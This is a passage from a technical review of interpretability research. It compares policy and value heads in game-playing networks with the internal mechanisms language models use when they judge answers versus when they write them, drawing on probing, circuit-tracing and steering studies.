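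Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant to the choice of name. Replacing that information with its equivalent for the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. A circuit that contains only the components that produce correct answers leaves out such influences. Two circuits traced from correct answers and correct verdicts could therefore overlap almost completely and still reveal little about whether the model makes the same mistakes when it writes answers and when it judges them.

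## Networks built with a policy output and a value output

Programs that learn to play games are the simplest case for this question, because many of them have separate outputs for acting and judging. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output predicts how well the game will go from the current position. Designers can train one version in which the two outputs share a network body and another in which each has its own, then compare them. This comparison is much harder to make with a language model, whose answers and verdicts come from the same output layer.

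Reinforcement learning researchers call the part that produces the policy the actor and the part that predicts value the critic. The critic helps to train the actor. Suppose the critic gives a position a 60% chance of winning, and the actor tries a move and wins. The result beat the prediction by 0.4, so training makes that move more likely. On average, this difference is the advantage of taking action a in state s:

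A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking that action in it.

### Why a policy need not contain value

To choose a move, a policy only has to compare the available moves with one another. The choice doesn't depend on whether they are all good or all nearly hopeless.

The algebra is clearest for an idealised policy called soft-optimal, which picks better actions more often. A temperature τ controls how strongly it favours them:

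π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

If we define the state's value as V(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ), which includes a small bonus for having several good options, then taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Adding a constant to every Q in a state adds the same constant to V, which leaves Q − V and the policy unchanged.

Suppose a model is halfway through a mathematics problem and can continue in two ways, with a 0.9 and a 0.8 chance of success. If it chooses using a softmax over these chances at a temperature of 0.1, it picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. On a much harder problem, where the chances are 0.2 and 0.1, it picks them with the same probabilities. Its policy output is the same for both problems, although it will succeed about 87% of the time on the first and 17% on the second.

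Value doesn't determine the policy either. If two continuations' chances of success change from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.9, the value stays the same but the best choice switches.

For text, the argument extends to whole answers. Each token leads to exactly one new state, so if the only reward R comes at the end, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to

τ log π(y|x) = R(y) − V(x)

for a question x and a complete answer y. A soft-optimal writer therefore gives better answers to the same question a higher probability. But without knowing V(x), we can't tell from the probability alone whether an answer is any good. The probabilities contain enough to choose between two answers to one question, but not enough to give either of them a score.

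Real language models are not soft-optimal, and the algebra only concerns outputs. A network could calculate both chances of success in full and subtract them at the last layer, and a probe would then find value in its activations. Experiments are needed to determine what trained networks contain.

### One network or two in Go

The early versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used one network to choose moves and another to predict the winner, as DeepMind (2017) describes. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, used a single network for both. For a position s, it outputs (p, v) = f(s), where p contains the move probabilities and v predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training minimises

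l = (z − v)² − π_searchᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result z. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from π_search, the recommendations of a search through possible continuations. The third penalises large weights θ.

The search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to score the positions it reaches. The policy then learns to imitate the search. The value output therefore affects the policy both by helping to train the shared body and by shaping the moves that the policy copies. The second effect would exist even if the two outputs shared nothing inside the network.

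In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the effect of combining policy and value in one network. They trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games, using an older and a newer architecture, each with policy and value either combined or separate. Combining them slightly lowered accuracy in predicting professional players' moves, but it reduced the error in predicting the winner and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 97% against the weaker player.

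Some of this gain came from speed. Every player had five seconds per move, and running one network takes less time than running two, which leaves more time for search. Silver and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, that training for both goals pushes the network towards one representation that serves both. The Elo comparison can't separate these explanations, though giving each player the same number of search steps per move would have come closer to doing so. The drop in move prediction is also hard to interpret, because a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

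The two-output design is still in use. All the chess models in *Chessformer* (2026) have a shared body and two heads, each made of a few layers that produce one output. The value head averages the body's activations over the whole board, then predicts a win, draw or loss. The policy head scores pairs of squares that a piece could move from and to. The two heads can therefore use quite different information from the shared body.

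### Interference in video games

Sharing can also do harm, because the two goals can require opposite changes to the same weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. If the critic's error dominates training, the shared body may become good at predicting value but poor at supporting better moves. If the actor's error dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training. *DNA* (2022) also reports that the policy's training signal is much noisier than the value's, and uses a toy network that has to learn two unrelated functions, sin(5x) and cos(5x), from noisy examples to illustrate the danger.

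Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The usual baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried to keep the benefits of sharing without the interference. Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the first, the actor and critic train as separate networks. In the second, the actor's network learns to predict value through an extra output, with a penalty for changing its move probabilities:

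L = ½(V_actor − V_target)² + β · KL(π_old, π_new)

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The actor's network therefore learns features that predict value while its behaviour stays nearly the same.

PPG learned faster than PPO with a shared network in nearly every game. Its performance suffered when the second phase came too often. PPG worked almost as well with one shared network as with two, as long as errors in predicting value didn't change the shared weights during the first phase. One network could therefore hold the features for both outputs, and the interference seems to have come from training it for both at the same time.

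Removing all sharing between the policy and value networks was worse. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports that when Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO with fully separate networks, the agents made no visible progress on many of the games. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and a shared network can also learn from predicting value.

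Raileanu and Fergus argue, however, that the actor can also learn the wrong features when a shared network is trained to predict value. They compare two levels of a game called Ninja that begin with the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds. The best first move in both is to go right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the reward of 10 for finishing is worth less the later it arrives. With a discount of 1% per step, chosen here for illustration, the starting values would be 7.9 and 6.1. The two openings differ only in their backgrounds, so the critic has to learn something like "a black background means a short level". If the actor shares the critic's network body, it may come to rely on that feature too, which is useless on new levels.

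Their algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and the value, and trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage, Q − V, is the part of an evaluation that a soft-optimal policy already depends on. It leaves out the state's overall value, V, which the policy doesn't need. The scores below are averages over all 16 games after training on 200 levels of each, with PPO's score set to 100.

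| Algorithm | What trains the actor's network | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Moves and value together | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Moves and value in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Moves and advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |

PPG did better on the levels it had trained on, while DAAC did better across the full range of levels, almost all of which were new. In a follow-up on four games, Raileanu and Fergus kept the networks separate but had the actor's network predict value instead of advantage. Scores on new levels fell, so separating the networks doesn't by itself explain DAAC's result.

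They also found that PPO agents that predicted value less accurately tended to do better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because those agents had trained on more levels, up to 10,000 instead of 200. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and would improve performance on new levels anyway.

### What separate actors and critics represent

Actors and critics can need entirely different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent needs to represent only whether the current part is defective to act well, but it needs only the number of parts left to predict the value of acting well.

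They then trained agents on Procgen with shared and separate networks, and estimated how much information the activations contained about several quantities. These are the changes for PPO when the networks were separate, relative to a shared one:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
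| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor came to represent more about actions and less about particular levels, and the critic did the reverse. The networks also specialised under two related algorithms, including PPG. With PPO, separate networks outscored a shared network with four times as many parameters.

That last result conflicts with Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, in which separate networks failed. They trained their agents for 100 million steps, while Garcin and colleagues trained theirs for 25 million on the benchmark's easy setting. The two groups also used different code. It isn't clear which difference matters. So even within one benchmark, researchers can't yet say in general whether an actor and critic should share a network.

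The second row of the table is surprising because the separate actor represented more information about value than the shared network did, even though it was never trained to predict value. The critic's estimates might have taught the actor to extract that information, or they might have steered the agent into situations where the screen contains more of it. To find out, Garcin and colleagues divided the information about value in the activations by the information about value in the screen images. The shared network had extracted 89.3% of what was available and the separate actor 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The actor hadn't become better at extracting the information, so the extra probably came from what was on the screen.

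A policy does not need to contain information about value, but this actor's network retained about 90% of the information about value in the screen images. The exact share is uncertain because the estimation method sometimes understates the information in the images. Much of the value information in the network's activations may have come from the input, though someone who found it there could easily have concluded that the actor had learned to evaluate its situation.

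### Evaluation inside chess networks

AlphaZero applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess as well as Go. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained linear probes at each of the 20 blocks in AlphaZero's shared body to predict human chess concepts. One concept was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. After 10 blocks, the probe explained more than 75% of the variation in this score once the network had trained for at least 64,000 of its million steps. Early in training, the probe explained very little.

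Among the probe's largest errors, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish can leave such captures to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network has to do some of the looking ahead itself. The probe seems to have picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation rather than just a copy of Stockfish's.

This evaluation is readable halfway through the body, well before the policy and value heads separate. But as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, their probes don't show what the evaluation causes. It might help to choose moves, or it might only feed the value head.

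More recent studies do intervene on chess networks, though often only to explain the moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), for example, analyses only the policy of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine similar to AlphaZero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek also focus on Leela's policy in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), but they compare it directly with the value output. They collected 8,648 puzzles that the policy gets wrong even though the right solution appears at an earlier layer. They found these solutions by passing each layer's activations straight to the policy head, skipping the layers in between. The right move is usually a sacrifice, and the policy usually replaces it with a quieter move.

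Sandmann and colleagues then compared the value head's estimates for the positions after the right move and after the policy's choice. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move, even though it shares a body with the policy that chose the other move.

This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, for two reasons. The value head received the board after the move, so it had one less step to work out. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles where the policy gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board, so the network was likely to evaluate these positions well. The result may mostly reflect a computational generation-verification gap, in which recognising a winning position is easier than finding the move that leads to it.

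In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right solution survived until just before the final MLP layer. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the policy solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A late preference for safe play seems to override a solution the network has already found. Recording the value head's estimates under the same steering would show whether this preference comes from an evaluation that both heads share or affects only the choice of moves.

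The full engine can often recover from the policy's mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the right move. The search starts from the same faulty policy but also evaluates the positions that follow.

### How far this carries over to language models

The benefits of sharing seem to depend on whether the features that predict success also help the network to act. In Go, the whole board is visible and self-play supplies millions of games, so a feature that predicts the winner is likely to reflect something real about the position. In Procgen, the critic could memorise a few hundred levels by their scenery. The equivalent for a language model would be a superficial sign that a question is hard. A model could use it to predict quite accurately whether its answer is right, but not to write a better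 one.

Language models differ from these networks in other ways. A critic is trained on the outcome of every game, whereas ordinary language-model training only requires predicting the next token. When a language model judges an answer, the word "Correct" is an output of its policy, so any value signal has to be found in the activations, as later sections describe. Reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, are closer to critics.

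The derivation suggests that if a model's writing is roughly soft-optimal, the model could use the quantities that guide its writing to choose between two answers to the same question, but would need something more to score a single answer. Intervening on those quantities should then disturb its preferences more than its scores. How well this prediction holds depends on how close real models come to soft-optimality.

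The single-network version of PPG also makes it harder to infer separate mechanisms from the effects of training. In Procgen, the same body could serve both outputs well, and the schedule of the updates made much of the difference. So if training a language model to judge made it worse at writing, the cause could be the training schedule, rather than the two abilities using different features that compete for space.

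## The circuit that produces a verdict

A language model's verdict on a text can change with the format of the question. For example, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, gives a similarity rating of 3 out of 5 to two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. But when asked whether the sentences are similar, it answers "No".

These verdicts are less contradictory than they seem, because a model could estimate the similarity at 3 and require a higher score to answer "Yes". Feldhus and colleagues use this example to propose a similar explanation, in which the model first forms a judgement that doesn't depend on the requested format, and other parts of the network then turn it into a digit or a word. If this is right, an identifiable part of the network forms the judgement, and researchers could test whether the model also uses that part when it writes.

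### Tracing a rating

The printed digit is too coarse a measure to trace. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 models to rate answers one at a time, in pairs where GPT-4 preferred one of the two. On a 5-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal rating in 92.6%, so more than 40% of the pairs were ties. The probabilities of the digits give a finer score, the expected rating:

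EV = Σ_r r · P(r)

Suppose the model gives the digits 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the lake sentences. It will usually print 3, but the expected rating is 3.2. A change inside the network that raises the expected rating to 3.4 would not show in the printed digit.

Feldhus and colleagues trace what raises or lowers this number. They use minimal pairs, which are prompts with the same template and number of tokens but opposite correct answers. In the similarity task, one prompt contains sentences that people scored 4 or higher, and the other contains sentences they scored 2 or lower. In the other tasks, the model judges how grammatical a sentence is, how consistent a hypothesis is with a premise, how helpful a response is, or how positive a Yelp review is. The models are Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma-3-12B and 27B.

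Only the helpfulness task, from the RewardBench benchmark, involves evaluating an answer to a request. In the Yelp task, the model identifies what the reviewer thought rather than judging the quality of the review.

To compare two sentences, a model has to bring together information from different token positions. The tracing method, position-aware edge attribution patching, therefore also scores the connections between positions. For an attention head that carries information from token i to token j, the score is

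score(i → j) = m · A_ji · (V_i,clean − V_i,corrupted) · ∂EV/∂Z_j

V_i is the information the head can pass on from token i, A_ji is how much token j attends to token i, and Z_j is the head's output at token j. The factor m is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one. The pairs are split evenly between these two cases, so without m the scores of a connection that always favours better text would cancel out.

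### The Latent Evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring edges for each task. In Gemma-3-12B, the component overlap (intersection over union) was 62% between the circuits for consistency and similarity, and 49% between those for grammar and helpfulness. They then traced a second circuit for each task, using the same texts but asking for a label instead of a rating. They call the overlap between a task's two circuits the Latent Evaluator. The parts that appear in only one of the two are called Task Formatters.

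Of the 17 attention heads analysed for the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three appeared in both the rating and labelling circuits, nine only in the rating circuit, and five only in the labelling circuit. The three shared heads carry information to the position where the model gives its verdict.

The shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, and all nine rating-only heads are in earlier layers, so some of the processing that differs between the two formats happens before the last shared step. This doesn't fit a simple sequence in which the model evaluates first and formats afterwards. Feldhus and colleagues also look at the words that the activations most resemble, and these fit the sequence better. In the later middle layers of every model, they include "confirm", "verify" and "identical", and they become digits or labels only near the output. But this is a correlation, and the network may not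 use those words' directions for anything.

As defined, the Latent Evaluator can also include components that have little to do with evaluating. For example, a component that identifies what the boy is doing in each sentence would be included because it helps with both the rating and the label. To remove such components from the overlap, researchers would have to trace a third circuit while the model performs a task on the same sentences that doesn't involve judging them.

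### How much of the rating the circuits explain

To test the rating circuits, Feldhus and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt, restored the clean activations on the highest-scoring edges, and measured how far the expected rating moved towards its clean value. If the expected rating is 3.2 on the clean prompt, 1.4 on the corrupted prompt, and 2.9 on the partly restored run, the circuit has recovered 1.5 of the 1.8 points lost, or 83%.

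In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference, while random edges recovered almost none. For helpfulness in Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and Yelp reviews, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama 3.1 8B on consistency and Yelp reviews, where it rose slowly or reached only about 40%.

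This is good evidence that a small set of connections can carry the difference between a high and a low rating, at least while the rest of the network keeps running. It is weaker evidence that no other connections can. Feldhus and colleagues compared their circuits with those from a slower method that tests each connection in a separate run, using a sample of ten pairs from the consistency task. The connections found by the two methods overlapped by only 2 to 3%, which was still above chance.

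### Moving a judgement between formats

If the Latent Evaluator represents a judgement in a way that doesn't depend on the format, that judgement should be transferable from one format to another. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while a model gave a text a high rating, then inserted them while the model labelled a text that it would normally label negatively. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed to the positive label, such as "Yes".

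| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100 | 5 | – | 50 | 97 |
| Grammar | 100* | 92* | 25* | 15 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 100 | 41 | 22* | 8* | 5* |
| Consistency | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Yelp | 66 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*At most 26 pairs.

The result is striking for Qwen2.5-7B, but in 11 of the 24 combinations, fewer than 10% of verdicts changed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the Task Formatters. The consistency task, for example, has three possible labels, which may split the inserted signal.

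This explanation is difficult to test with transplants alone because it can account for either result. If a transplant works, the evaluator carries the judgement, and if it fails, the formatter blocked it. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that the activations themselves might be specific to a format. They reject this mainly because of their steering experiments, in which they averaged the difference between the activations for better and worse texts in one task and added it during another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction from the grammar task raised the average expected rating for consistency from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, random vectors of the same length lowered ratings instead. For the lake sentences, steering along a single learned direction in one head changed the rating from 3 to 4.

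However, all of these tasks use the same scale, so a direction that stands for "a high number" would produce the same results as one that stands for "a good text". If the direction stands for a high number, one taken from a yes/no task shouldn't raise ratings, and mostly it didn't. With a direction from the yes/no version of the similarity task, the average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.40 to 2.74 in Gemma-3-12B. It hardly changed in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, and rose from 3.04 to 3.47 in Llama 3.1 8B.

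Feldhus and colleagues interpret this failure as support for separate formatters. It seems to be at least as much evidence against a format-independent judgement, since the direction came from the shared components, which come before any formatter. Transplants from labelling to rating also had little effect. In 22 of 24 combinations, they raised the printed rating to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. Using a scale on which 1 is the best rating would help distinguish the two explanations, because a judgement of quality should then lower the digit.

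There is fairly strong evidence that a signal from rating can also determine a label in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, the evidence that rating and labelling share a common judgement depends heavily on the task.

### Removing the Latent Evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues tested whether the part of the network that carries judgements also does much else. They took the components that the Latent Evaluators for grammar, consistency and similarity had in common, set them to zero, and tested the models on other tasks. They didn't use the helpfulness task, the only one that evaluates answers, to choose these components.

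The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the removal. The number in brackets is the average accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and type.

| Model | Set to zero | Clinical knowledge | True/false claims | Completing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
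| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |

Feldhus and colleagues call every model except Gemma-3-12B "modular", because removing the Latent Evaluator damaged their performance on knowledge questions no more than removing random components did. A model can be modular in this sense and still need these components for more than judging. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, lost 30 percentage points on clinical questions when they were removed. The random baseline is also uncertain because it averages only three sets of components, and for Qwen2.5-14B on clinical questions, the standard deviation between the sets was 31 points.

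Gemma-3-12B is the exception because its accuracy on clinical questions fell to 18%, far below the random baseline. Much of this depended on the three shared attention heads. Removing only those heads lowered its accuracy from 79% to 63% on clinical questions and from 52% to 38% on physics, while removing three random heads had almost no effect.

The other half of the comparison is the damage to judging itself. According to the main text, removing the Latent Evaluator makes judgement collapse, but the intervention described in the appendix differs from the one in the table. In the appendix version, the researchers replaced the activations on the circuit's edges, a few at a time, with activations from the corrupted prompt. The right answer to that prompt is the opposite one, so the replacement removes evidence for the right verdict and adds evidence for the wrong one. The faithfulness test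 already comes close to implying that judgement would collapse under these conditions.

A fair comparison would zero the same components in both kinds of task and include random sets in both. The existing results show that the circuits influence ratings and that their shared components matter less than random ones for some knowledge questions. They don't yet establish how much more the models depend on those components for judging than for other tasks.

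### What the ablations imply about writing

The last column of the ablation table is the study's only test that resembles generation. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of France is", and has to produce the next word without seeing any candidate answers. Feldhus and colleagues used 300 such facts and scored only the first token.

Removing the Latent Evaluator nearly destroyed recall in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but so did removing random components, so the damage isn't evidence of a special link between judging and recall. In the two Gemma models, removing the Latent Evaluator reduced recall by 13 and 16 percentage points more than removing random components did. One of these models is Gemma-3-27B, which Feldhus and colleagues call modular based on the question-answering results.

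Without the ten components, Qwen2.5-7B could complete only 4.7% of the facts, but it still labelled 84% of claims correctly as true or false. Labelling a claim is a kind of evaluation, so a general evaluator should matter for that task, yet the model could still do it without these components. They seem to be involved in rating sentences rather than in every kind of verdict.

The three heads in Gemma-3-12B come closest to the opposite pattern. Removing them made the model worse at choosing between answers in the multiple-choice tests of clinical knowledge and physics, but hardly changed recall (60.3% before and 60.0% after) or accuracy on true/false claims. The heads may help the model compare options, or they may just help it print the letter of its chosen option, which neither of the other tasks requires.

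The components that three judging tasks share can also matter for completing a fact, and in the Gemma models they matter more than random components. But the results don't show that writing an answer is separate from judging one, or that a signal about quality guides the writing. Both halves of the Latent Evaluator come from judging tasks, and Feldhus and colleagues didn't trace a circuit for writing or test how well a model writes without these components.

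In a fairly simple experiment, a researcher could have each model write responses to the RewardBench requests with the Latent Evaluator intact, with it removed, and with random components removed. People or a separate model would then grade the responses. The researcher could also steer the models along the direction that raises ratings while they write, to test whether the writing improves, worsens, or merely changes.

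### Directions for a judge's biases

A circuit can explain how a model reaches a verdict even when the verdict is unfair. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes inside a model when irrelevant information affects its scores. They took 4,500 questions with answers and changed only how each answer was presented, for example by adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. This note lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered its scores, though by less.

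For each type of bias, Xu and colleagues selected cases where the irrelevant information had strongly changed the score, then compared the activations with and without it. They estimated a bias direction in six ways. Some methods averaged the change in activations, and others fit a boundary between biased and unbiased examples. Methods of the same kind gave very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. Between the two kinds, the similarity was 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but means the directions overlap only partly. Each type of bias seems to occupy about three to five dimensions rather than one.

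Adding a bias direction to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered its score, much as the irrelevant note had. Subtracting the direction from the activations for a biased example brought the score back towards normal. Random directions of the same length had far smaller effects.

In their most useful control, Xu and colleagues swapped the directions for different types of bias. The direction for the wrong type of bias moved scores 40 to 50% as far as the right one, but roughly three to four times as far as a random direction. So part of each direction is specific to one type of bias, and another part may simply lower scores in general. Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions can control the scores, not that the biases normally depend on them alone.

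The steering experiments measured scores and checked that at least 93% of the steered outputs were still valid, but they didn't measure generation. A model that can still output a number from 1 to 10 may have lost much of its ability to write. Testing its writing wouldn't settle whether writing and judging use the same representations, because these directions represent things that should be irrelevant to an answer's quality. Even if steering along them left the model's writing unchanged, a shared signal for quality could still exist elsewhere.

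### Preferences that don't reach the verdict

Biases can also keep a model's verdicts from reflecting better information in its activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compared models' verdicts with probes trained on the same models' activations, using LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse of two answers often looks better. Across 50 open models, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on the adversarial part of the benchmark, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. The probes agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

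Much of this gap comes from answer length. The better answer in this benchmark tends to be shorter, and always choosing the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' agreement fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. The models' activations therefore contain some information about which answer is better that their verdicts don't reflect, but considerably less than the unadjusted figure suggests.

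The gain from probing also varied with the benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that, across eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage over the verdicts tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the human labels (rank correlation 0.90). On two other benchmarks, where the judge rated answers one at a time, probing gave no clear advantage.

The JudgeBench result matters most here because each pair contains one right answer and one subtly wrong one. Verdicts averaged over both orders were right 54.5% of the time, and the better of the two kinds of probe was right 54.8% of the time. If these models had a strong internal signal of correctness that their verdicts didn't reflect, the probe should have been clearly more accurate than the verdicts on these pairs. A more complicated probe might find such a signal, or the models might need to work through the problem before they have one.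 But these results suggest that probes mostly correct for distractions and help little when the judge can't tell which answer is right.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the models by patching in activations from another prompt. This first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the network. Passing intermediate activations through the model's own output layer did not reveal the verdict until 91%. The network may therefore contain what it needs for a verdict well before the verdict can be read as an output word.

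Removing the attention heads most responsible for favouring an answer because of its position reduced that bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction for length eliminated the preference for longer answers, but didn't make the verdicts agree with people more often.

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can read, activations that can change the verdict, and information that the judge used. They present evidence for the first two and leave the third open. The strength of the evidence for one of the first two is also a poor predictor of its strength for the other. The earliest point at which patching could change a model's verdict was almost uncorrelated with how much a probe improved on that verdict (rank correlation 0.06).

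Girrbach and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for ordinary ratings. They tested the expected rating, the probability of "yes" when a model is asked whether an answer is good, and probes at the position where the model would print its rating. The expected rating and the probability of "yes" picked the preferred answer about as accurately as printed ratings did, or up to 5 percentage points more accurately. However, the probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, so it was a poor measure of how good an answer was.

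Probes helped most when the problem was in the model's output. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, didn't follow the prompts for the other two methods, but its activations still contained a usable score. Failing to follow prompts is therefore one way a model can have a judgement it can't report.

Feldhus and colleagues compared similar methods with a single direction from the Latent Evaluator. On the helpfulness task, this direction matched human preferences slightly better than the printed rating in four of five models. The expected rating, which is calculated from the output probabilities, did better than the direction in four of five. The output probabilities are therefore often enough to recover a judgement, though locating it inside the network helps explain it.

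Girrbach and colleagues' rating tests use existing answers, so they don't measure whether the same signals influence an answer while the model is writing it.

### Small models that judge better than they report

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluating an answer requires much less capacity than generating one, so small models that write poorly may still contain good judgements.

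Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer mathematics and science questions, and had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, score the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then scored the same answers. Li and colleagues compared these four models' written scores with the predictions of probes trained on the models' activations.

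In one problem, Keaton climbs a 30-foot ladder 20 times and Reece climbs a 26-foot ladder 15 times. The answer correctly gives the total distance as 11,880 inches, and DeepSeek-V3 gave it full marks. When prompted for a written evaluation, Qwen3-1.7B gave it 2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, although it wrote that the final number was right. One of the faults it listed was that the answer converted each person's total to inches separately. The probe on the same model's activations predicted a 5.

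The pattern was similar across most of the tests. When Qwen3-1.7B had to sort answers to a set of harder mathematics problems into high and low quality, its written verdicts had F1 scores of 51 to 58, depending on which quality it was judging (F1 combines the accuracy and completeness of each label, up to 100). The probes scored 73 to 93. The written verdicts were not much better than calling every answer low, which would score about 45 because the data contained more low-quality than high-quality answers. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B on one of these tests, where its written verdicts scored 86.7 and a probe scored 88.1.

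Some of the probe results rest on very little data. The dataset for the fluency of answers to school mathematics problems had only 85 examples, 17 of them for testing. Many of the best probes also averaged the activations over every token of the prompt, so they could have picked up signs of quality scattered through the text, such as a missing step, that the small model never combined into a judgement.

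The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. A probe for logic scored 72.8 when trained and tested on the school problems, but only 27.2 on those problems when trained on the harder ones. If the test data had the same balance of scores, a classifier that rated everything high would score about 23. The low score may therefore reflect a misplaced threshold rather than a complete loss of information, but Li and colleagues' results don't show which.

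The bigger difficulty is that "writes poorly" refers to the small models' written verdicts, which are still evaluations. Li and colleagues didn't have the small models solve the problems, so they have no measure of how well those models generate answers. Their results support the narrower claim that a probe can extract better evaluations from a small model than the model writes when asked. To compare evaluation with generation, they would need to test both on the same problems in the same model.

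Li and colleagues did measure generation, but in a different model. They used the probes on Qwen3-1.7B to choose training examples for Llama 2 7B, which then solved problems about as well as it did with examples chosen by DeepSeek-V3. Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to label pairs of answers and trained small models on those labels. On LLMBar, one of these models preferred the better answer 78.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% after training on the judge's own verdicts. That test had only 80 pairs and measured preferences rather than written answers. In both experiments, information from inside a judge helped to train another network, but neither tested whether the judge uses that information when it writes its own answers.

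## Computing an answer and checking it

Sums are a convenient way to test whether models compute and check answers in the same place, because researchers can look for one right number in the activations. *The Validation Gap* contains the most direct evidence that models do the two in different places. It tests four small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Phi-3-Mini (3.8B). Each prompt contains a word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and ends just before the model has to say whether the reasoning is valid.

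### A check that compares two written numbers

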